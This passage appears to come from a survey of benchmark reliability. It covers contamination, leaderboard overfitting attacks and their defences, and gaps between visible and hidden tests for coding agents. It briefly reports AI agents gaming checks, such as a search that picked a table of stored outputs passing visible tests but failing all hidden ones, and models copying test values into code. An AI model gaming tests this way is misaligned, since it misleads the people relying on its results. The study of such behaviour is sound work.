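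The correction assumes that the model had not already seen the public questions. They are old and popular enough that it may have seen some of them, in which case part of the 10-point gap is also due to memorisation. With only 100 new questions, chance alone could move each score on them by nine or ten points.

Very close twins can hide memorisation, whereas more distant ones may be harder for unrelated reasons. A model that has memorised a question and its answer may recognise a reworded version and give the same answer, so it scores well on both and the gap disappears. To measure how much contamination such comparisons miss, *CleanScore* (2026) trained four models on the public wording of 100 questions, then checked how much of the known effect a comparison with reworded questions could detect.

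Other methods look for memorised text directly. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) examined 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects, and found signs that 13.8% of them were contaminated. The figure was 66.7% in philosophy, but subjects averaged only nine questions each, so that could mean six out of nine. In another test, six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had to supply an answer option or a word hidden from each question, and 72.5% of the questions showed signs of memorisation.

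The two percentages are far apart partly because they measure different things. A model can sometimes guess a missing option from the others, especially if the questions follow a pattern. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) used a similar test on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. All three guessed missing options much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some on the new questions, which they could not have memorised, and the authors suspect that patterns in the questions helped.

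*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of base models on 20 benchmarks. Base models have been trained on a large body of text but have not yet had the further training that turns them into assistants. Some could reproduce complete test questions with their reference answers. When the researchers gave no credit for these questions, some models' scores fell substantially and their ranking changed. This correction may be too harsh, since a model might have solved some of the leaked questions anyway. Still, the finding matters to anyone who trains a public base model further, because its later benchmark scores may partly reflect leaked questions rather than the new training.

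### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 to fix problems with the original SWE-bench, whose tests sometimes rejected correct fixes. Three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. Developers soon reported scores on this set with each major model release. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limitations in the models.

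It audited the 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks:

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests required one particular way of writing the repair | 35.5% |
| Tests checked for functions that the description didn't mention | 18.8% |
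| Other flaws | 5.1% |

The `get_annotation` task belongs to the first group because its tests import a function that the description never mentions. A task from SymPy, a mathematics library, belongs to the second. The original repair fixed three problems in one function, and the tests check all three, but the description covers only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

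The percentages imply about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. This limit is approximate, because some flawed tasks were very difficult but not impossible. OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the other 362.

The second reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, adapting to their replies. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's identifier, reproduced details of the description and the repair, including the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had been given the correct repair and could have revealed parts of it, so OpenAI used another model to check the strong cases for leaks. The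 published examples show that the models had seen some tasks, but not how many or how much this raised their scores.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected models' exposure to the benchmark, and it stopped reporting its scores. It recommended the public part of SWE-bench Pro instead. Using the same method, it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete repair. OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation.

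### When a pass suggests that the solver has seen the answer

Flawed tests and contamination are worse together. If a test requires a name that the task never states, a good programmer who hasn't seen the original fix will nearly always fail, while a model that reproduces the fix from its training data can pass.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model saw the repair for a given task during training, and that on a sound task it passes 95% of the time if it saw the repair and 80% if it didn't. A pass raises the chance that it saw the repair only from 10% to 12%. Suppose instead that the task requires a name it doesn't state, and the model passes 60% of the time if it saw the repair and 2%, by a lucky guess, if it didn't. A pass then raises the chance from 10% to 77%.

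GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter that the description didn't state, which the model recalled from the release notes of Django, a framework for building websites. Knowing Django's history is useful to a programmer, but the benchmark was meant to measure whether a model could repair the code from the description. A better programmer who didn't remember the project would score lower on tasks like this.

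A pass is weaker evidence of exposure if the solver could have inferred the name, for example from similar functions in the same project. OpenAI notes that some models might guess `get_annotation`. Removing such tasks makes a score more meaningful, but a benchmark's designers can also include something similar on purpose. *CleanScore* describes a tool, DyePack, that plants markers in a benchmark before its release so that models trained on it can be detected.

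### Question generators and dated benchmarks

Generating new questions for every attempt, as many homework systems do by changing the numbers, prevents solvers from memorising all the answers, but they can still pass with a rule that works only for one type of question. Suppose a program varies the names and numbers in "Ana has 5 apples and buys 3 bags of 4. How many apples does she have?" A solver can learn to add the first number to the product of the other two. That rule works for every question the program can produce but fails if Ana gives some apples away. Kortemeyer's physics students each had their own numbers too, and still tried one formula after another.

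A generator therefore prevents solvers from passing by remembering specific questions, but they may still pass by learning its templates, which a model trained on thousands of its questions has plenty of chances to do. Language models can write more varied questions than a template can, but checks for originality often look only at wording. *CoEval* reports that none of its 400 generated questions shared a sequence of 13 words with 491 items from public benchmarks. That rules out direct copying from those items, but a question with new wording can still have the same structure as an old one. To find out whether solvers have learned the skill, an examiner needs some questions from a different source, as Koretz and colleagues did when they wrote their third test.

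Dated benchmarks use problems that appeared after the model's training data ends. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends keeping the tasks newer than the model and stresses that a solution must not reach the agent while it works. If someone fixed a bug last week, the fix can't be in an older model's training data, but an agent with internet access might find it.

New problems also go out of date as soon as developers train on them. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language skills, notes that contamination can't be undone and becomes more likely as a benchmark ages. If its designers replace the problems every few months, they have to work out whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder set. Repeating some questions in each set would help them tell, but those are the questions later models are most likely to have seen.

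Designers can instead keep the questions private. *M-GATE* publishes only a leaderboard and a few example questions that aren't part of the test, which makes its results harder for outsiders to reproduce. OpenAI recommends protecting published tests with passwords and filtering them out of training data. It has also paid experts to write private tasks that trained reviewers mark, which costs more than collecting problems from the web. Even when the questions are secret, developers who see their scores can inflate them by keeping the changes that raise them, without memorising any questions.

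## How choosing by a public score inflates it

*Adaptive overfitting* is score inflation caused by choosing each new submission based on earlier scores on the same test. Unlike contamination, it can happen even if the model wasn't trained on any of the test questions.

### Scoring 60% with random answers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. Suppose a competition uses a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Contestants send in their answers, and the organiser replies with the percentage that are right. One contestant takes these steps:

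1. Fill in 100 answer sheets by flipping a coin for every question, submit them all and note the scores.
2. Reverse every answer on each sheet that scored below 50%, so that a sheet with 480 right answers becomes one with 520.
3. For each question, take the answer that most of the 100 sheets now give, and submit these majority answers as a final sheet.

The final sheet scores about 60%. The explanation starts with a single random sheet, which has 500 right answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or 15.8. The average distance from 500, in either direction, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation, or 12.6. The reversals turn every shortfall into a surplus, so the sheets now average 512.6 right answers, or 51.26%.

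On a typical question, an average of 51.26 of the 100 sheets have the right answer, with a standard deviation of 5. The majority is right if more than 50 sheets are right. That threshold is 1.26 votes below the average, or about a quarter of a standard deviation, and about 60% of a bell curve lies above that point. With 400 sheets, the average rises to 5.05 votes above half but the standard deviation only doubles to 10, so the majority is right 69% of the time. For k sheets and n questions, the expected score is Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below the point z standard deviations above its mean.

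Suppose each sheet also contains random answers to 1,000 new questions that the organiser doesn't score until the end. The earlier scores contain no information about these answers, so they are still random after reversing and voting, and the final sheet gets about 50% of them right.

| Random sheets submitted | Best single sheet | Majority vote | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
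| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 400 | 55% | 69% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

Picking the luckiest sheet gains only a few points, however many sheets there are. Combining the small amount of luck in every sheet gains far more. Blum and Hardt's original attack discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them, and would score about 57% with 100 sheets. A longer test also reduces the gain, so with 10,000 questions, reversing the low-scoring sheets and combining all 100 would give only 53%.

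An analyst can make the same mistake without meaning to. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 variables of pure noise and a label set by a coin flip. They used half the cases for training and held out the other half. Their simulated analyst found variables that seemed to predict the label in the training half, kept those that pointed the same way in the held-out half, and combined the 500 strongest. The combination scored over 63% on the held-out half, although nothing could beat 50% on new data. The score was inflated because the analyst used the held-out cases both to choose the variables and to score the combination, which is easy to overlook because checking each variable on held-out cases looks like a precaution.

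### Limiting what each score reveals

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is a *reusable holdout* called Thresholdout. The analyst can examine the training data freely but can query the held-out data only through a program, which compares a model's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score plus random noise. The program also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the exact held-out score by probing.

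Suppose the threshold is four points. If a model scores 72% on the training data and 71% on the held-out data, the program returns 72%. If it scores 80% and 70%, the program returns a score near 70%. Each time the gap exceeds the threshold, the program uses up part of a fixed budget, and it stops returning scores when the budget runs out.

Until then, if the held-out set is large enough, every reply is very likely to be close to the model's true score, no matter how the analyst chose the models. With n held-out cases, the number of queries can grow exponentially with n, as long as fewer than roughly n² of them overfit the training data. In the noise simulation, Thresholdout prevented the false 63%. When 20 of the variables carried information, the analyst could still build a good predictor. The simulation used a lower threshold and less noise than the proof requires, so it shows that the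 method can work in practice but doesn't test the formal guarantee.

Blum and Hardt's defence, the *Ladder*, relies on the fact that a leaderboard only has to show the best result so far. It releases a new score only if that score beats the previous best by a set step, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a step of one point and a best score of 71%, a submission that gets 71.6% leaves the board at 71%, while one that gets 72.4% moves it to 72%.

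A score can rise by a full step only a limited number of times, so only a limited number of reply sequences are possible. Each sequence leads a given contestant to one final submission, and on a long enough test it is unlikely that any of these submissions scores much better than it would on new data. Blum and Hardt prove that, after k submissions on a test of n items, the error in the displayed best score is at most of the order of (log k/n)^(1/3), whereas ordinary scoring allows errors of the order of √(k/n). Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 raises the first figure by only about a quarter but multiplies the second by ten.

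Even without a minimum step, only about five of 100 random sheets would, on average, beat every earlier one, so the contestant would have few useful sheets to combine. The Ladder also seems to do honest contestants little harm. Blum and Hardt used it to rescore 1,785 submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, and the rankings hardly changed. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness in the Ladder that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

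Both defences require an organiser who keeps the answers secret and controls the replies, so they can't protect a fully public test suite, which developers can run on their own computers as often as they like. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes Kaggle's simpler safeguard. Contestants see a public leaderboard during the competition, while a private one, based on other data, stays hidden until the end. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a physics competition with nearly 2,000 participants in which one team adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth on the private one.

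### Why heavily used tests held up

The attacks show what is possible, but ordinary developers don't submit random answers. Researchers rebuilt two image tests to measure how much years of normal use had inflated scores. CIFAR-10 asks a program to sort small pictures into ten categories, and ImageNet has 1,000 categories. The researchers followed the original procedures closely to collect new pictures, then tested existing models on them. They reported the work in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019).

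Accuracy on the new pictures fell by 3 to 15 points for CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 for ImageNet. The order of the models stayed almost the same, and each point of improvement on the old tests corresponded to more than a point on the new ones. If developers had been fitting their models to the old pictures, the newest and most carefully tuned models should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

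The results were similar in competitions. Roelofs and colleagues (2019) compared public and final results in over 100 Kaggle competitions. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports that Roelofs and colleagues found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have proposed several explanations:

- **Developers act only on clear improvements.** Blum and Hardt point out that someone who ignores small differences is in effect running the Ladder.
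- **The models are similar.** Mania and colleagues (2019) found that competing models often make the same predictions. If two models agree on 95% of the questions, luck can separate their scores only on the other 5%, so 1,000 similar models amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent chances.
- **Many tests have more than two possible answers.** A wrong answer to a yes-or-no question reveals the right one, but a wrong label on ImageNet rules out only one of 1,000. Feldman and colleagues (2019) showed that this can weaken an attack.
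- **People don't use all the information in old scores.** Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modelled analysts who rely mostly on recent results or stay close to their starting point, and so overfit less than a deliberate attacker would.
- **Successful methods are simple to describe.** A winning model may take hundreds of experiments to find, but its design often comes down to a short list of familiar choices, which leaves little room for quirks of the test.

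Bertran and colleagues tested the last explanation with AI agents that developed models for eight datasets, making up to several hundred attempts on each. Scores on the data that guided the agents stayed close to scores on held-out data. The researchers then gave new agents the training data and a description of each successful method, limited to 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The new agents matched the original result within a 5% margin in 38 of 41 cases.

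In another trial, the agents did just as well when the only feedback was whether a model had beaten the previous best. If N sequences of such replies are possible and the test has n questions, the score is within √(ln(2N/δ)/(2n)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. In Bertran and colleagues' example, with 5,000 questions and 50 submissions, about 14 million sequences could lead to the seventh improvement. The error bound is still only 4.7 points because it depends on the logarithm of N.

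Direct tuning on a test can also do little harm. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 models on two image and three language datasets. For each type of model, they tried 30 combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns, and chose the best by its score on either the test or separate data. Choosing on the test inflated scores, but the effect was often small compared with other sources of random variation, and the ranking barely changed when every model was tuned that way. Comparing a model tuned on the test with one tuned on separate data was still unfair, and a company can try far more than 30 combinations.

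### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

Leaderboards for language models have since become valuable advertising. Chatbot Arena shows users replies to their prompt from two anonymous models and asks which reply is better. It turns the votes into scores, and a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions and could choose to publish only the best score. By their count, Meta tested 27 private versions between January and March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten.

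*The Leaderboard Illusion* shows how luck affects the results by reporting a test in which two identical copies of a model scored 1069 and 1052. Four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins of the two scores overlap. They do, but the overlap also supports the complaint, because a company that publishes only the higher of two such scores owes its higher ranking to luck.

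The two sides disagree widely about how much a company can gain. Singh and colleagues' paper reports simulated gains of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena estimates 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, argues that the larger figures combine luck with real differences in quality. If the versions really differ in quality, choosing the highest score partly means choosing a better model, which is what a benchmark is for.

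The identical copies' error margins, about 20 points either way, allow a rough check. If these are the usual 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 20 points too high on average. Four times as many votes would halve that excess. So luck alone probably adds much less than 100 points, but enough to move a model past several close rivals.

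LMArena says that this bias fades as new votes come in after release. It promised that if a company tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the model's score "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. Singh and colleagues want companies to publish every score, including those of private versions. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and most of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on it.

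Fresh votes can't remove every kind of inflation. A version may really be better at pleasing Arena users without being better at much else, and its score would stay high after more votes from the same users. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of similar prompts. The win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mixture, while other tasks benefited little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't establish a similar gain on the Arena itself. Koretz and colleagues found a comparable problem in a school district, where pupils did as well on a parallel form of the test they had prepared for but worse on a test with other kinds of question.

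### Leaderboards with many scores

Language-model leaderboards often report results for each task as well as an overall score. Allouah and Duchi (2026) show in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that this can weaken the Ladder's protection. When the tasks can be weighted in many ways, far more submissions can rank first under some weighting than would set a record on a single ranking, and each one receives feedback. For a fixed number of tasks, the test size needed for accurate scores grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of tasks reaches about that logarithm, the necessary size grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

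Allouah and Duchi then adapted Blum and Hardt's attack to saved results from four benchmarks. Each submission was a "router" that randomly assigned each question to one of two existing models. A final router took a majority vote among the promising ones. In one version, the attacker saw a router's overall score only if it set a new record. In the other, the attacker saw a router's score on each task unless an earlier router had matched or beaten it on all of them.

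A *false winner* is a final router that ranks first on the questions used for feedback but not on held-out ones. The table also gives the 90th percentile, across trials, of the gap between the best published score and the best held-out score.

| Benchmark | False winners, overall records only | False winners, task scores | Gap, overall records only | Gap, task scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 56% | 93% | 3.9 points | 6.4 points |
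| LiveBench | 76% | 88% | 7.2 points | 10.5 points |
| HELM Lite | 1% | 99% | 2.0 points | 4.6 points |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 61% | 100% | 3.5 points | 11.9 points |

No final router ranked first on the held-out questions in any trial. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on LiveBench and 32,768 on the others, far more than an ordinary developer would send to a leaderboard. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often normal development causes similar errors. Their results mainly show that the reassuring evidence from image tests and Kaggle, which mostly involved a single score, may not apply to these leaderboards.

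### What a gap between public and held-out tasks means

A benchmark with both public and held-out tasks seems to offer a simple way to detect tuning. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for the difference in scores between the two sets. It has 100 public tasks and 150 held-out ones, which ask agents to find and repair security flaws that the researchers inserted into real software. In the first results, for 11 agents, pass rates on the two sets differed by an average of 2.7 points.

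That average ignores which set of tasks each agent did better on. Six agents did better on the public tasks and five on the held-out ones. When differences in opposite directions offset each other, the average advantage on public tasks was about 0.7 points. Hy4 Preview had the largest advantage on the public tasks, at 7.8 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had the largest on the held-out ones, at 6.3 points. The public tasks came out at the same time as these results, so developers had no earlier public release to tune to.

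Chance could produce gaps of this size. Judging from how Claude Opus 5.5's passes were spread over the tasks, a random split into sets of 100 and 150 would give such an agent an average gap of about four points. The sets also cover different material. The public set includes 16 of the 28 tasks on cryptography and secrets, one of the easiest categories, but only 4 of the 25 on checking input.

A gap therefore combines the effects of tuning, chance and, as with two forms of a school test, any difference in difficulty. A reader who saw only the drop of 11 to 14 points on the rebuilt ImageNet test could have wrongly blamed it all on overfitting. A difference in difficulty can also hide tuning. If the public tasks are five points harder, an agent whose developers have gained five points by tuning will show no gap.

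The first 11 agents tested on CWE-bench averaged 0.7 points higher on the public tasks than on the held-out ones, which gives an estimate of how much easier the public tasks are. If a future agent scored 12 points higher on the public tasks, most of that gap would need another explanation, such as tuning or contamination. A five-point gap in a single agent would be much weaker evidence of either, since Hy4 Preview had a larger gap in the first results.

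The held-out tasks also need protection from repeated use. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues will test agents on them on request, and the main leaderboard score combines all 250 tasks. A developer who asked for many evaluations and kept the best version each time could fit the held-out tasks too. The gap between public and held-out scores might then stay small while both became inflated.

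## Programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones

CWE-bench compares an agent's scores on two sets of tasks, but researchers can also compare a single program's scores on visible and held-out tests. Programs that pass nearly every visible test often fail many held-out ones, and most of these failures seem to come from ordinary mistakes the visible tests didn't catch.

### Three passing tests and a wrong program

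Suppose an online shop needs a function that calculates what a customer pays. Members get 10% off the goods. Delivery costs $5, but it's free if the customer pays at least $50 for the goods. A programmer writes a function that checks the $50 minimum against the list price instead of the discounted price.

| Order | Correct total | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Non-member, goods listed at $40 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
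| Non-member, goods listed at $60 | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Member, goods listed at $40 | $41.00 | $41.00 |
| Member, goods listed at $52 | $51.80 | $46.80 |

The first three orders are the visible tests, which cover the delivery charge, free delivery and the discount. The function passes all three but undercharges by $5 on the fourth order. The specification plainly covers that case, since the member pays only $46.80 for the goods and so owes the delivery charge. But no visible test combines the discount with an order just above $50.

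Every finite suite leaves room for such mistakes, because a program that passes could return anything for inputs that the suite doesn't contain.

### Overfitting before coding agents

Researchers in automated program repair were studying this problem in the 2010s. Their tools took a program that failed some of its tests and edited it until it passed them all. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) defines an *overfitting* patch as one that passes all the developers' tests but isn't a good general solution to the bug. It cites one study of repairs to C programs in which 73 to 81% of the patches overfitted, and another in which the rates for three tools ranged from 92 to 98%.

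Earlier evaluations of automated repair tools missed much of this overfitting because they judged each patch by the same tests the tool had used to create it. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues judged patches by an independent test suite. They found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to make passing tests fail as to fix failing ones. They also found that novice programmers overfitted, and that the tools did no worse than the novices.

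*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018) distinguishes patches that only partly fix a bug from patches that break something else. Automatically generated tests helped prevent new breakages but did less to get the original bug fully fixed. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) had found that extra tests changed the patches without making the wrong ones correct. One likely reason is that every test needs an expected output, which a tool can copy from the old program only where that program works.

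The early programming benchmarks for language models also had small test suites. According to *DolphCoder* (2024), HumanEval has an average of 9.6 tests per problem and MBPP, a similar collection, has three. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced a tool that generated about 80 times as many tests for HumanEval and exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests. A smaller set of well-chosen tests, one forty-seventh the size of the expanded suite, was about as effective. By those figures, it had about 16 tests per problem, compared with about 770 in the expanded suite.

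### Large programs written from scratch

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between visible and held-out tests on much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for the data format JSON to an operating system kernel. Each task has a reference program of about 1,500 to 110,000 lines of code that passes every test.

On average, each task has 59 visible tests, which each exercise one feature, and 93 held-out tests, most of which combine features. For a database, for example, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test may require all three in one query. The agent can read in the specification that users will combine features this way.

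In about 2,000 runs, agents wrote code, ran the visible tests and revised their work. Every model scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones.

Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which nine runs in ten stay below, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. However, length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some long ones divided neatly into separate parts.

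Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to these interactions, which grow in number faster than the features do. Ten features make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Sparser testing may also contribute. Tasks over 25,000 lines have almost the same number of visible tests as those under 10,000 (54 against 53), so they have one test for roughly every 840 lines, compared with one for every 100 in the shorter programs.

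Weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and held-out scores. They scored nearly as high as stronger models on the visible tests but fell further behind on the held-out ones. A buyer who saw only the visible scores would have little reason to pay for the stronger model.

More searching didn't reliably help. Zhao and colleagues compared three strategies: repeatedly revising a single program, doing the same but keeping the version with the best visible score, and branching out from the most promising versions. No strategy had the smallest gap with every agent. With more steps, the typical gap never disappeared and the worst gaps often grew.

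Choosing by the visible score can discard the better program. In one run, the search produced a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It then selected a table of stored outputs that passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

### A gap without any gaming

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference the "reward hacking gap" and treat anything above zero as a sign that the agent gamed the visible tests. The table of stored outputs was certainly an exploit, but their definition also covers honest mistakes. For example, the shop's function passed three visible tests and failed a held-out one because the programmer did two steps in the wrong order.

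In *Countdown-Code*, a study of how models learn to exploit checkers, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) write that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is "not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking". Ordinary errors and incomplete generalisation can have the same result. The researchers therefore had another model look for more specific signs, such as values copied from the visible tests into the program.

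A difference in difficulty can by itself produce a gap between visible and held-out scores, as with CWE-bench's two sets of tasks. Suppose every feature of a database works alone, but any two have a 10% chance of interfering with each other. A query that combines three features contains three pairs, so it works 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. If each visible test uses one feature and each held-out test combines three, the database scores 100% on the visible tests and 73% on the held-out ones, even if the agent wrote the best program it could.

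In SpecBench, one agent's database passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that came from a join. Zhao and colleagues say this is "not the agent deliberately reward hacking", and they found deliberate exploits were rare. Their examples therefore don't support the name they gave the measure.

They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developer had tuned it on a different suite of over 900 C programs and never on SpecBench, so it could not have overfitted SpecBench's visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and only 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the 14.5-point gap came from 61 held-out tests that check whether the compiler rejects invalid programs. The suite used to tune it contained only valid programs. Failing to reject invalid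 programs is a real fault, but those 61 tests check a separate requirement instead of combining features from the visible tests.

An earlier experiment by the same group has a similar problem. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The visible measure was the speed of each program alone, and the held-out measure was whether training a complete AI model became faster. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26 percentage points after 10 steps to 58 after 100. Some agents may have exploited the visible measure, but a real improvement to one program can also be too small to speed up training noticeably. If a program takes up 5% of the training time, doubling its speed cuts the total by only 2.5%.

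A small gap can also be misleading. A compiler that doesn't work fails both suites, so its gap is zero. The held-out score is a better guide to the program's quality. Researchers could find out how much of a gap comes from working against the visible tests by having agents write the same programs without seeing those tests, but SpecBench doesn't include this comparison.

### Repairs to scientific software

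In *SWE-bench Science*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found large gaps in repairs to existing software. Their 119 tasks come from 98 scientific projects. One task is to make two descriptions of the same crystal give the same energy. Agents can run public tests while they work. The private tests vary the amount of data and the order of the input, and include boundary values. Some also check for hard-coded answers or partial repairs.

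| Agent's model | Average score on public tests | Average score on private tests | Tasks with every private test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 75% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 73% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 76% | 40% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 97% | 52% | 14% |

The last column is much lower than the private average because many repairs passed most of the private tests but not all. Agents had more trouble getting the new behaviour right than preserving what already worked. Depending on the agent, 95 to 98% of the private tests that passed before the repair still passed afterwards.

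Xu and colleagues read the eight agents' failed repairs and sorted them by cause. Of the 639 failures they sorted, 33% were incomplete repairs, such as a correction to one module that didn't carry through to the others. Another 28% came from misunderstanding the science, and 24% from failing to extend a principle to new cases. Only 15% fell into a category that includes both patching the visible symptom and investigating the wrong thing. So in most of these failures, the agent seems to have attempted the real task and fallen short.

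### When agents have only their own tests

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, studied agents that had to decide when they were done. They built 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting with the code left from the previous request. Hidden tests graded its work on every request, but the agent never saw the results.

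On average, the ten agents completed 95% of requests when they handled each one separately on human-written code, but only 51% of whole chains. Small failure rates compound. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, 20 requests would all succeed only 36% of the time. The agents completed 39% of chains without a mistake and another 12% after repairing earlier mistakes.

Cuadron and Gupta found that agents declared a request finished once their own tests passed, although passing those tests barely reduced the chance of a mistake. An agent that misreads a request can put the same misreading into its tests. Reviewing finished code didn't help much either. When agents were asked whether an implementation was correct, they were right only 53% of the time.

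In the experiment, letting agents see the human-written tests for earlier requests, rather than hiding them, raised success on the next request by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data. Agents did about equally well on agent-written and human-written code, and showing the tests changed the small difference between the two by only −0.4 to +1.5 points.

This is evidence that old tests help agents avoid breaking existing features and learn a project's conventions. It doesn't show what happens when agents can see the tests that will grade the current request, because Cuadron and Gupta hid those in both versions.

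A little outside feedback helped. Agents completed 59% of chains when, after each failure, they were told only that verification had failed and had one chance to make a repair. Naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of the bare message. But the repairs also broke other things, and the share of chains in which a previously passing test failed at some stage rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

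### Auditing the graders

Hidden tests also miss mistakes. In *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write new tests for problems from the programming contest sites Codeforces and AtCoder. The researchers counted a failure only if the input obeyed the problem's rules and independently written correct solutions agreed on the expected output.

On 41 recent Codeforces problems, 596 programs by language models passed all the public sample tests, but at least 63 of them, or 11%, were wrong. Xie and colleagues audited 20,375 programs that people had submitted to AtCoder and that had passed its full hidden test suites. One agent's tests found 589 of them wrong, and five agents' tests together found 906, or 4.4%. Both rates are minimums, because the tests may have missed some mistakes. The rates also come from different problems and solvers, so the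 difference between them doesn't measure how much better the hidden suites are than the sample tests.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro for tests that reject correct work and tests that let incomplete work pass. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer study. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks to be broken. Human engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. The engineers judged tests that let incomplete work pass to be the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

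So most of the flaws were of other kinds, such as tests that require details the task never states, which tend to fail correct work. But the filter identified suspicious tasks from records of failed attempts. An incorrect program that passes isn't recorded as a failure, so the audit may have missed more of the weak tests than of the overly strict ones.

### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, may reject a correct patch if it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared maintainers' judgement with test results in *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It recruited four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. All but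 31 of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

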